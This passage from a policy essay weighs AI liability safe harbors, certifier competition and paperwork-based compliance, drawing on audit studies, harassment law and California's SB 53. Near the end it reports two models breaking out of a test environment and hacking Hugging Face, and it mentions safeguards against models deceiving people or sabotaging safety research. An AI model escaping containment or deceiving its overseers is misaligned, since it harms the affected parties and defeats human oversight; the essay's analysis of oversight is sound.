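- In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched these rechecks earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate earned $700.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also rechecked a sample of factories that had stayed under the ordinary system. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

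| Result | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particulates, an air pollutant, while the rechecks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors apparently invented figures that showed compliance without looking suspiciously good. The reforms removed most of the false reports, though the gap between 39% and 14% suggests that some auditors were still inventing figures.

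Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the reformed system. Honest firms choosing to join the trial therefore cannot explain the difference, which came mainly from how the auditors worked and were paid.

More accurate reports also led to less pollution. Six months after the last audits, average emissions at factories in the reformed system were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The improvement was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and limiting the influence of extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share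 of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance.

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. But the pollution auditors reported jumped when pay for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Rechecks do little if a factory can still reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again, and assigning auditors at random is little help if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

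An AI certifier's findings are harder to check than a pollution auditor's. Anyone with the right equipment can remeasure the smoke from a boiler ten days later and expect a similar answer, while two careful teams can disagree about how dangerous an AI model is. The Gujarat regulator also had real power over factories, and in the year before the trial it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of those in the study at least once. Honest reports would have had less effect if nobody had acted on them.

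### Car inspections in New York

The Gujarat trial changed how auditors got their work but not how many competed for it. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied competition directly in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, using 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 inspection stations in New York State. The state licensed private stations to test cars and fixed the price. Most stations also did repairs, so a driver who passed might come back as a customer for years.

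Each additional competing station within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by almost 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for neighborhood and for each car's make, model, age and mileage. About 7% of cars failed, so an extra competitor turned roughly one failure in 80 into a pass. This average effect is small, but the effect of the first competitor was about three times as large, and pass rates kept rising until a station had five or six competitors.

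Station locations were not random, so areas with more stations might have had higher pass rates for some other reason. Several results make leniency the most likely explanation. Some stations tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars or a power company's trucks, and had no customers to lose. Their pass rates were no higher when more stations were nearby. Luxury cars, whose owners were less likely than other drivers to switch stations, did not benefit from competition either.

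A difference in the test rules for older and newer cars provides further evidence. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes, but this also resets some of the car's internal self-checks. Inspectors could accept two incomplete self-checks in cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one in newer cars, which made the newer cars harder to pass dishonestly. Competition raised pass rates for the older cars but had almost no effect on pass rates for the newer ones.

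New stations responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. They had few regular customers and could not offer lower prices, and about three-quarters closed within two years. AI certifiers would nearly all be new, and some would depend on winning their first few clients. The result for newer cars is more encouraging, because it suggests competition does less damage when the test is hard to manipulate. A certifier would find it harder to be lenient about whether a model can take over a simulated network than about whether a developer has exercised "heightened care".

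### Certificates that protected children's websites

Neither study involved a certificate that gave legal protection, but American law on children's privacy has offered one for more than two decades. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 restricts how websites and apps collect data from children under 13. Private organizations can ask the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, to approve their certification programs. A company chooses an approved program and pays it, and the law treats the company as complying with the FTC's children's privacy rule if it follows the program's guidelines.

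TRUSTe ran one of these programs and sold other privacy seals. It told the public that it reviewed every certified company each year. In November 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 and agreed to give the FTC more detailed reports on its children's program. The allegations covered its seals in general, so they do not show how many of the skipped reviews involved children's sites. But in 2017 TRUSTe paid New York $100,000 after the state's attorney general found that TRUSTe's scans for tracking software had missed most or all of the children's pages on some clients' sites.

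The FTC approved Aristotle International's program in 2012. Aristotle withdrew from the system in 2021 after FTC staff warned that it might not be monitoring its members properly, and the FTC removed it from the approved list.

The FTC tightened the rules for these programs in 2025. The programs must now publish lists of the companies and services they certify, and tell the FTC more about their business models, the complaints they receive and how they discipline members. Parents, journalists and rival companies can therefore check more easily whether a certified app behaves well, but companies still choose and pay the program that certifies them.

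In *"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"* (2018), Irwin Reyes and colleagues tested 5,855 free Android apps for children and identified 237 as certified under an approved program. They found no clear sign that certification had led to higher privacy standards.

*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (Benjamin Edelman, 2011) compared websites with and without privacy seals, using safety ratings based on problems such as spam and harmful downloads. Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Sites certified by BBBOnline, a competing program with somewhat stricter requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

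Edelman's explanation is that an honest, well-known site has little need for a seal, while a dubious one has a strong reason to get one if the certifier checks little. The study does not show that TRUSTe's seal made any site worse. But the best-known certifier was lax even though it had a stricter competitor, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public will reward strict certifiers.

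These cases are a closer parallel to AI safe harbors than pollution audits or car inspections, but certification protected companies mainly from government enforcement, because the children's privacy law gives parents no right to sue. Certification that blocked claims for deaths and injuries would probably be worth more to an AI developer, giving the developer more reason to look for an easy certifier.

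### The defense of competing certifiers

Ball expects competition between certifiers to improve their methods, and relies on government to prevent a race to the bottom. If the public commission revoked a certifier's license, all its clients would lose their protection, so developers would have reason to avoid a certifier with a bad reputation.

That threat works only if revocation and payment are both likely enough. In the example, choosing the lenient certifier saves the developer $5 million. If the certifier has lost its license by the time of the accident, the developer may have to pay for $15 million of expected harm. If it would have to pay for all of that harm, the developer should choose the strict certifier only if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that the commission will act in time. If only one harm in ten would lead to payment even without the protection, losing it costs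 the developer an expected $1.5 million, which is less than the savings even if revocation is certain. Payment could easily be that rare for misuse, the only harm that Ball's plan covers.

In Gujarat, too, an auditor that filed a false report could lose its certification and have its other reports voided. The threat did not prevent widespread false reporting, probably because the regulator rarely checked. Ball's commission would improve on this by auditing certifiers periodically, but much would depend on whether it repeated some of their tests or only read their files. The FTC could also withdraw its approval of a children's privacy program, but it did not act against TRUSTe until about eight years after the first skipped review.

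*Regulatory Markets*, by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, offers a somewhat different defense. The government sets target outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and requires companies to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. A regulator keeps its license only if it achieves those outcomes. Because oversight is mandatory, companies cannot avoid a strict regulator by going without one, as a developer could under Ball's voluntary plan.

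Judging certifiers by outcomes would work well for harms common enough to measure, such as fraud carried out with a company's chatbot, but badly for catastrophes. The lenient certifier in the example had a 40% chance of getting through three years without an accident, and for rarer disasters the chance would be much higher. The government would have to judge the certifier on its testing instead, which would take much of the expertise it hoped to get from the private sector.

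Defenders also argue that certifiers will protect their reputations, because a certificate from a discredited organization is worthless. But certifiers also have a reputation among their clients, and Duflo and colleagues point out that being known as lenient can bring in business. Even established firms may become more lenient to compete for clients. Bennett and colleagues cite research by Becker and Milbourn, who found that bond ratings became more generous after a third rating agency entered the market.

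The New York results are less damaging to Ball's argument than they first appear. The state had fixed both the price and the test, so leniency was one of the few things stations could offer. AI certifiers could compete by finding dangers faster or at lower cost, a benefit that neither the New York study nor the Gujarat trial measured. Both sets of results suggest that competition is safest when someone other than the client judges the certifier's work, and the most promising remedies try to arrange this.

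### Changing who chooses and who pays

An agency could keep a list of qualified certifiers and assign one to each developer at random, as the researchers did in Gujarat. A certifier would then gain nothing by pleasing the developer, because the developer would have no say in whether the certifier got more work.

The main practical difficulty is a shortage of qualified people. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated that specialized safety evaluation organizations had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Many of these groups specialize, so a random draw could send experts on biological weapons to a developer whose main problem was deceptive behavior. One solution would be to choose only the lead auditor at random and let it hire specialists. Developers might also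 worry that an auditor would carry their secrets to a competitor, though they already face that risk when they share auditors by choice.

Random assignment would not have to end the competition that is supposed to improve methods, though Ball might object that it would. The agency could assign more developers to the certifiers whose results held up best when rechecked. Certifiers would then compete to find problems that others missed.

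The developer could also pay its fee into a common fund, which would pay the certifier. If the developer still chose the certifier, this would achieve little, because the developer could still decide who got the money. Other possible payers include insurers, large business customers and an industry body financed by a levy. Brundage and colleagues think insurers deserve particular attention because they want an accurate estimate of the risk, though a full safe harbor would remove that interest by removing the claims.

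*Frontier AI Auditing* does not recommend any one of these arrangements, because there is little evidence on which works best. It does call for progress toward alternatives by the end of 2026, before the industry gets used to developers paying their own auditors. Its many contributors include Ball and Gabriel Weil, who disagree about safe harbors, though contributors did not have to endorse every claim.

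### Checking and penalizing certifiers

A government agency could repeat a random sample of each certifier's tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. With AI, a different result would not prove that the certifier had been careless, because evaluators' choices can strongly affect how well a model performs. The agency would need the certifier's full records to see whether the tests were run properly, and a copy of the exact model tested, since developers often update their systems.

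An agency could avoid some of these problems by testing certifiers with flaws it planted itself. Duflo and colleagues mention theoretical work by David Rahman, who proposes secretly changing something that a monitor is supposed to notice and seeing whether the monitor reports it. An agency could train a dangerous behavior into a model, submit the model to a certifier as if it were an ordinary product, and see whether the certifier found the problem. The agency would know the right answer in advance, which it never does with a developer's real model. The test would be fair only if a competent certifier could reasonably have found the flaw.

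Conflict-of-interest rules are easier to adopt. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no shares in the companies they audit, and people who move between developers and auditors to observe a waiting period. They also want auditors to avoid depending on a single client for much of their income. Other professions often limit one client's share to 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. That limit would be hard to meet in frontier AI, since an auditor with six equal clients and no other work would get about 17% of its income from each. The paper therefore suggests that AI may need a higher limit.

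It also calls for an auditor's pay not to depend on the result, but adds that this is not enough, because an auditor may still expect future work to depend on a favorable report. Developers also choose whether to let outside evaluators test their models, and largely set the terms, so an evaluator that publishes an embarrassing finding may worry about losing access to the next model. A legal duty to give auditors access would reduce that worry, even if developers still paid them.

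Lawmakers could also make certifiers pay when their clients cause harm. If the certifiers in the example had to pay 10% of the cost of any accident, the lenient one would expect to pay $1.5 million per client and the strict one $0.5 million. The lenient certifier would therefore have to charge about $1 million more. Its clients would still choose it, because they would save $5 million on testing. The difference in fees would outweigh those savings only if certifiers paid more than half of the cost. An accident would then cost the certifier more than $250 million, which no organization with 20 or 50 employees could afford without insurance.

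Making certifiers liable only for carelessness, such as skipping a promised review, would be more practical. A certifier that did its job properly would owe nothing, so a small organization could survive in the business. Similarly, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends legal protection for good-faith auditors only if they follow established best practices. A certifier could still openly set a low standard and carefully check that developers met it, so the government would still have to approve the standards. The paper proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could set standards, examine audits and withdraw an auditor's credentials. It would be modeled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

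### What the 2026 rules require

The laws that California and Illinois passed in 2026 rely mostly on conflict-of-interest rules. In both states, the developer still chooses the auditor and pays it.

| Rule | Does the developer need an audit? | Limit on the auditor's pay | Effect of a good result on injury lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 as introduced | No | None in the bill | Defeats any claim except intentional misconduct |
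| SB 813 as enacted | No | Cannot depend on the result | The jury may consider it |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, for large frontier developers from 2028 | Cannot depend on the result | No immunity |

The final text of SB 813, which GovBuddy reproduces, calls a state-designated certifier an IVO. A state agency must consider whether an IVO can manage its conflicts of interest and reach conclusions free of the developer's control. A designated IVO must report relevant changes in its funding every year. The agency's procedures for suspending an IVO must take account of conflicts of interest, misleading reports and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence. But the law does not require anyone to recheck an IVO's audits, so the agency may have trouble discovering such failures.

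The law lets an IVO charge a developer "reasonable market rates", but in Gujarat the market rate was well below the cost of a proper audit. An agency that wants thorough work should therefore ask whether the fee would cover the tests, as well as whether it is normal for the industry.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, complained in a letter to McNerney that the bill set few objective minimum qualifications for IVOs. The bill did not require experience, recognized accreditation or independent proof that an applicant's methods worked, yet a state designation could give the applicant credibility with customers and courts. The group's members include companies that might face audits, and it would rather companies assessed their own risks, which would remove the independent check. Its criticism is still fair, although the agency has until 2028 to write stricter qualifications.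 Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI, one of the group's members, supported SB 813 and the companion bill AB 1405.

AB 1405 requires the state to set up a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From then on, only registered auditors can carry out the audits the law covers, which assess whether a developer has the internal controls needed to comply with state law. The law also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, as Fox-Sowell reported. A registry can keep out unqualified people and make it easier to exclude auditors who break the rules. But Gujarat's auditors were certified too, and a developer can still choose the most lenient registered auditor.

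Developers have less reason to choose a lenient certifier under these laws than they would have had under the original SB 813. The original defense required only a valid certificate, but under these laws the plaintiff's lawyer can ask who chose the auditor, how much it was paid and which tests it left out. An audit that looks bought could hurt the developer in front of a jury, so a developer that expects to go to court should want an auditor who can defend the work under cross-examination.

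Some developers will have to choose their auditors well before the state rules take full effect. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

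## Documenting risk instead of reducing it

Even a strict certifier can check only what the law requires. Suppose the developer of the water utility's AI agent writes a protocol promising to test each new version against thousands of false sensor readings. A safe harbor could protect the developer for having the protocol, for following it, or for selling an agent that keeps the chlorine at a safe level. The residents care about the chlorine, but the protocol is much easier to produce and show to a court.

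### Procedure, adherence and result

In the earlier example, a developer could reduce the risk of a $500 million accident by spending $2 million on the required tests or $7 million on the full set. Suppose a document describing the required tests costs $200,000 to write. The table shows the least a developer could spend to earn full protection under each of three possible conditions, if courts applied that condition perfectly.

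| Condition for protection | Developer's spending | Chance of accident | Expected harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a written protocol | $0.2m | 6% | $30m |
| Has a protocol and followed it | $2.2m | 3% | $15m |
| Has cut the chance of an accident to 1% | $7m | 1% | $5m |

If the law asks only for a protocol, the danger stays the same.

A document is the easiest thing for a court to check, because the court only has to read it. To find out whether the developer followed its protocol, a court needs test logs and testimony from engineers, and it may have to decide whether the tests they ran were the ones the protocol required. The level of risk is harder still to check, because nobody can observe a 1% chance of an accident. An accident doesn't show that the developer failed to reduce the risk, since a developer that has cut it to 1% will still have an accident one time in a hundred.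 A law that protected only developers that have had no accident would have no effect, because nobody sues them. A usable test of results has to rely on something measured before any accident, such as how often the agent exceeds the chlorine limit in an independent trial.

A document that is easy to write is poor evidence of care. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and that every careful developer has a protocol, as do nine in ten careless ones. A court that sees a protocol should then raise its estimate that the developer is careful from 50% to only about 53%. Test logs that every careful developer has, and that only one careless developer in ten could fake, would raise it to 91%. Once a protocol earns immunity, the remaining careless developers have a strong reason to write one too, and if they all do, a court can't use protocols to tell careful developers from careless ones.

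### The harassment defense

American employers have had a defense partly built on written procedures since 1998. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination at work, and courts treat severe or pervasive sexual harassment as a form of it. In two decisions issued on the same day, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, the Supreme Court made employers liable for harassment by supervisors but gave them an affirmative defense. The employer has to prove two things:

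- It took reasonable care to prevent harassment and to correct it promptly.
- The employee unreasonably failed to use the employer's complaint procedure or to avoid the harm in some other way.

The Court did not require a written policy in every case. But a policy with a complaint procedure helps an employer on both points, because the employer can offer the policy as evidence of care and ask why the employee never used the procedure.

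An employer cannot use the defense if the supervisor's harassment led to what the Court called a tangible employment action, such as firing or demoting the victim. The defense also does not apply to harassment by coworkers, for which an employer is liable only if it was negligent, meaning it knew or should have known about the harassment and failed to act. An employee who complains promptly will usually defeat the second part of the defense.

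Having a policy is not supposed to be enough, either. Boca Raton had one, but the city never distributed it to its beach staff, including the lifeguard Beth Ann Faragher, and the Supreme Court ruled that the city had not taken reasonable care. Under the Court's ruling, lower courts must consider what an employer did as well as what it wrote down, so the defense's effect depends on how closely they examine the employer's conduct.

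### How judges treated policies and training

Judges had been giving employers credit for policies well before 1998. *When organizations rule* (Lauren Edelman, Linda Krieger and colleagues, 2011) analyzed a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges increasingly deferred to grievance procedures, formal evaluations, antiharassment policies and similar structures, and ultimately inferred from the mere presence of these structures that the employer had not discriminated.

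Judges were most likely to defer when the plaintiff had little clout, and when the legal theory required them to rule on features of an organization that outsiders cannot observe. The second finding is worrying for AI because outsiders cannot observe whether a developer took its own safety tests seriously, so a judge may be glad to rely on a protocol.

In *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) found that in federal opinions from the first 35 years after the Civil Rights Act, employers were much more likely to win when the judge relied on their procedures without examining them. That does not prove that the reliance decided the cases, because employers with elaborate procedures may have treated people better, and judges who already favored the employer may have cited its policy as a convenient reason. Written opinions also leave out the many disputes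 that settled.

Nearly all of these opinions came before the Supreme Court created the defense, so judges can defer to documents even when no safe harbor requires it. They could defer to audits in the same way under the final version of California's SB 813, although a plaintiff's lawyer can still challenge the audit. A safe harbor that protected any developer with the right documents would make that challenge irrelevant.

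### Which programs changed workplaces

Judicial deference would do little harm if policies and training reliably reduced harassment, but surveys of federal workers give some reason to doubt that they do. In both 1980 and 1987, 42% of women said they had experienced harassment in the previous two years, although three-quarters of federal workers had completed training by 1987. In 1994, when four-fifths of workers knew how to file a complaint, the figure was 44%. These surveys are hard to interpret because training may teach people to recognize and report harassment they would once have overlooked.

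Dobbin and Kalev (2019), in *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs*, tried to avoid this problem by measuring the share of women in management. Harassment often drives women out of their jobs, so a program that reduces it should help a company keep women who are managers or might become managers. Dobbin and Kalev followed 805 private employers from 1971 to 2002 and estimated how that share changed after each employer adopted a program.

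| Program | Average change in women managers | Where the change was clearest |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint procedure | Fewer Asian-American women, no clear change for other groups | Fewer black, Hispanic and Asian-American women where women held under 7% of management jobs |
| Training for managers | More white, black and Asian-American women | White women up about 16% where women held under 7% of management jobs; the other three groups up 14% to 16% where women held over 37.5% |
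| Training for all employees | Fewer white women | Fewer white women where women held over 37.5% of management jobs |

Training for managers treated them as allies of the victims and taught them to recognize signs of trouble and step in. Training for employees typically listed forbidden acts and penalties, which treated them as potential offenders. Laboratory studies have found that some men respond to this with more hostility. Complaint procedures can also expose the people who use them to retaliation. In one survey of federal workers, 66% of those who filed a complaint reported retaliation.

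The share of women managers is an indirect measure, and employers did not adopt these programs at random. A company might have set up a complaint procedure after a scandal that was already driving women away. Dobbin and Kalev adjusted for each employer's stable characteristics and for its other personnel policies, which reduces this problem but cannot remove it. They also considered whether manager training worked only by signaling that the company favored equality. If so, diversity training for managers should have had the same effect, but it did not.

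The results suggest that some programs helped and others hurt, depending on the content and the workplace. A court that accepts the existence of a training program as evidence of care would give an employer the same credit for either kind. Complaint procedures are an even weaker sign of care, because 95% of companies already had one when the Supreme Court ruled in 1998. The study covers only four years after the rulings, so it cannot show whether the defense made workplaces better or worse.

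### Cosmetic compliance

The law professor Kimberly Krawiec had already described the general problem in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). Krawiec observed that American law in many fields, including environmental, securities and health care law, reduces or removes companies' liability if they can show that they have "effective" internal compliance programs. These programs typically consist of conduct codes, training and monitoring. But the outward signs of an effective program are "easily mimicked", and courts have trouble judging whether one works, especially after something has gone wrong.

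A company that profits from breaking a rule can therefore copy the signs of an effective program, avoid liability and keep the profit. Its managers may also prefer a weak program if they gain from the misconduct while the company bears most of the losses. An AI executive whose bonus depends on a launch date could be in that position.

Krawiec also pointed out that even companies that sincerely want to obey the law buy additional procedures that may do nothing except protect them in court. They do so because every large organization has some violations, and the law is harsh on a company whose program was less extensive than others in its industry. In AI, writing a convincing safety protocol may well occupy the people who would otherwise be running the tests.

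The federal sentencing guidelines for organizations show why effectiveness is hard to judge. They reduce a company's punishment if it had an effective compliance program, and failing to prevent the offense does not by itself prove the program ineffective. This rule is fair, because no program catches everything, and a developer that has cut its risk to 1% may still have an accident. But it leaves courts to judge a program mainly by its design and paperwork.

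Krawiec concluded that little evidence available in 2003 supported the belief that compliance programs prevent misconduct, and suggested that many programs were largely for show. Later results on manager training show that this is too pessimistic as a general rule, and Krawiec also accepted that most managers want to prevent violations. A narrower version of the argument still holds, and it damages the case for safe harbors based on paperwork. Some programs work, but a court that can't tell which ones do will reward cheap imitations just as much.

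### Why a self-written protocol tends to be vague

Illinois's SB 3444 would have made this problem acute. To earn the bill's protection, a developer had to follow its own published protocol, but it could write a protocol that was as easy to follow as it liked. In practice, the bill came close to rewarding developers just for publishing a protocol.

A defender could answer that losing immunity is a severe penalty for breaking a promise. Suppose the developer in the worked example has promised to run the required tests, and would have to pay for every accident if it had no immunity. Running the tests costs $2 million. Skipping them leaves $30 million of expected harm, which the developer must pay for if the victims can prove that it broke its promise. The developer should therefore run the tests if it sees more than about a 7% chance that the victims could prove this.

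That reasoning holds only if the promise is clear enough to break. If a developer's protocol commits it to testing the water agent on 10,000 false sensor readings, the victims' lawyers can check whether it did, and the developer could lose its protection by stopping at 9,000. A promise of "appropriate testing" is almost impossible to violate. The more a developer promises, the more ways it has to lose its immunity, so a careful lawyer would advise it to promise as little as possible. Developers held to promises they write themselves will therefore write weak ones unless someone else sets the minimum content.

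### What California's required frameworks contain

California's SB 53, the frontier AI law that Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It took effect in January 2026. The law is not a safe harbor, because it gives developers no immunity from injury claims in return, but it has produced the kind of documents that a safe harbor might depend on.

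*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, explains the reasoning behind the law a year after its passage. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while it empowers government bodies to check their claims. The report treats the level of detail in frameworks as a choice California still has to make. It also concludes that the state must strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The report's advisory group included Ball, who has since joined OpenAI.

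Frameworks were vague before the law took effect. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other risky industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Most developers scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, the extra testing that a fixed list is most likely to omit.

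The low scores partly reflect a demanding comparison, since aviation has had decades to develop its rules. But a developer that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%, so most could have promised considerably more. Stelling and colleagues also found that developers often wrote that they "may consider" a step, or would take it "as appropriate", even for a decision as important as pausing development. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer kept its commitment. The scores measure only the written frameworks, so a developer could have a vague framework and test thoroughly, or the reverse.

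Promises can also change after publication. SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of developers' frameworks, commitment by commitment, and checked whether the developer's own account of each revision told readers what had changed. Eight of the revisions came with such an account, and they contained 392 material changes:

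- For 36% of the changes, the account told readers what had changed and in which direction.
- For 34%, it mentioned only the general topic or left out the substance or direction of the change.
- For 30%, it did not mention the change at all.

Across all 12 revisions in the study, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. For example, Google DeepMind had set one of its danger thresholds at AI "substantially accelerating" research compared with 2020–2024 rates, such as by doubling them. The new version dropped the doubling and replaced the dates with "historical rates". DeepMind described its capability levels as "sharpened" in its announcement, but an outsider would now find it harder to show that a model had crossed this threshold.

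SB 53 did not visibly improve how fully developers identified material changes. They failed to fully identify 60% of these changes in three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in five revisions afterward. The share of changes that weakened commitments did not rise either, going from 78% to 72%. With so few revisions, either difference could be chance.

The study's main weakness is that AI models did most of the initial classification, and no person other than Zhu checked it. The models were from Anthropic's Claude family, and some of the documents were Anthropic's own. Different models often disagreed about whether an account announced a change fully or only partly, though they agreed much more on whether it mentioned the change at all. Weaker wording also doesn't prove weaker practice, because a developer may drop a commitment to a test that no longer works. But the public cannot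 judge whether a change was sensible without knowing it happened.

### When outsiders can hold a developer to its word

Defenders of disclosure reasonably reply that a published framework gives outsiders a promise to compare with the developer's conduct. Without a framework, a developer that skipped a safety test would not have broken any public promise. The law can also punish a developer that lies. SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, how they manage those risks or whether they follow their frameworks, as the law firm ZwillGen explains.

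In February 2026, weeks after the law took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework required models with that rating to have special safeguards against behavior such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

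OpenAI denied any violation, saying that the framework required the safeguards only for models that could also operate on their own over long periods, and that this model could not. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure this kind of autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts. A small group of outsiders could raise the question only because OpenAI had published the framework, but they could not settle it because the framework was unclear and the evidence about the model's autonomy came mainly from OpenAI.

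In September, the group made a simpler complaint. It alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Outsiders can check this kind of promise without access to the company, because they only have to look for the document. The public, like a court, can therefore detect missing paperwork more easily than missing tests.

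The law did not cover some of the most serious conduct. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to reveal it. OpenAI then asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. That would help, because a document about a finished model contains little about what happened while the developer was building it.

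A published promise restrains a developer only if someone outside the company also finds out what happened inside it. According to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), SB 53 "provides no systematic way to verify compliance". ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, expects enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions. The Carnegie report gives a more hopeful view of government's powers to verify, but those powers don't oblige the government to check every developer regularly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise found that outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks remained limited, partly because no standardized external audits existed.

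Employees know best whether their company ran the tests it promised. But late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who its whistleblower protections cover, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer who fears losing their job is less likely to reveal that the test logs do not match the company's framework.

A developer must also stand to lose more money by breaking a promise than it saves. The law firm O'Melveny puts SB 53's maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. A developer that saved $2 million by skipping promised tests would still keep at least $1 million after paying for one violation, even if the state was certain to catch it. Penalties for several violations could exceed the savings, and a scandal could cost even more.

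Lawsuits can add much more to that cost if the law allows them. If the water agent poisoned the town, the residents' lawyers could show a jury the protocol in which the developer promised a test, then ask for the logs. Under a safe harbor that required only a protocol, the developer could use the same protocol to defeat their claim. A safety framework is therefore much more useful to the public when victims can use it as evidence than when it gives the developer immunity.

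General laws can also apply to misleading safety claims. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a series of cybersecurity incidents. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and being a "public nuisance" (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). The state will have to prove these allegations.

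If the suit succeeds, developers will have more reason to make sure what they publish is true, but also more reason to publish less, since they can't be accused of breaking commitments they never made. The law can prevent that by specifying what a framework must contain, such as which hazards the developer will test for, how many trials it will run and what result would stop a release. Zhu proposes a similar rule for revisions, which would require developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthened or weakened the commitment. The rule would not be hard to follow, since Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most of its revisions, though it did not do so for its largest one.

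## Whether liability itself discourages testing

The strongest argument for a safe harbor is that liability can discourage testing. If a company would have to pay more after an accident because it knew about the danger, it has a reason not to look for it. Defenders of a safe harbor expect developers to test more once they no longer fear that plaintiffs will use the results.

### How a test result becomes evidence

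Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, gives the fullest version of the argument. Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, also worked on the 2024 article by van der Merwe and colleagues.

A company that tests carefully can offer the tests as evidence of reasonable care. But the same records can help plaintiffs show that the product was capable of causing their injuries and that the company knew it. Courts can also add punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, if the company knew of a serious risk and disregarded it.

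Companies would have some reason to avoid bad news even if nobody could sue them, because it can hurt their reputation and attract scrutiny. But regulators can demand information from car and chemical makers or order recalls, which pushes those companies to test anyway. Ramakrishnan thinks the pressure on AI developers to test is much weaker. This is especially worrying because most of the expertise is inside a few companies, and nobody yet has a good understanding of some of the worst risks, such as a model evading human control.

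Strict liability would solve only part of the problem. Victims would no longer have to prove carelessness, but proof that the developer knew of the danger could still bring punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Evidence of what caused the injury would also become more damaging, because victims would need to prove little else. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights or offer the model only through its own servers, which can log how people use it. If a criminal uses the published weights in a cyberattack, the victims may never be able to show which model was involved. The developer can therefore reduce its liability by choosing the more dangerous release. Under negligence law, a jury could at least hold that choice against it.

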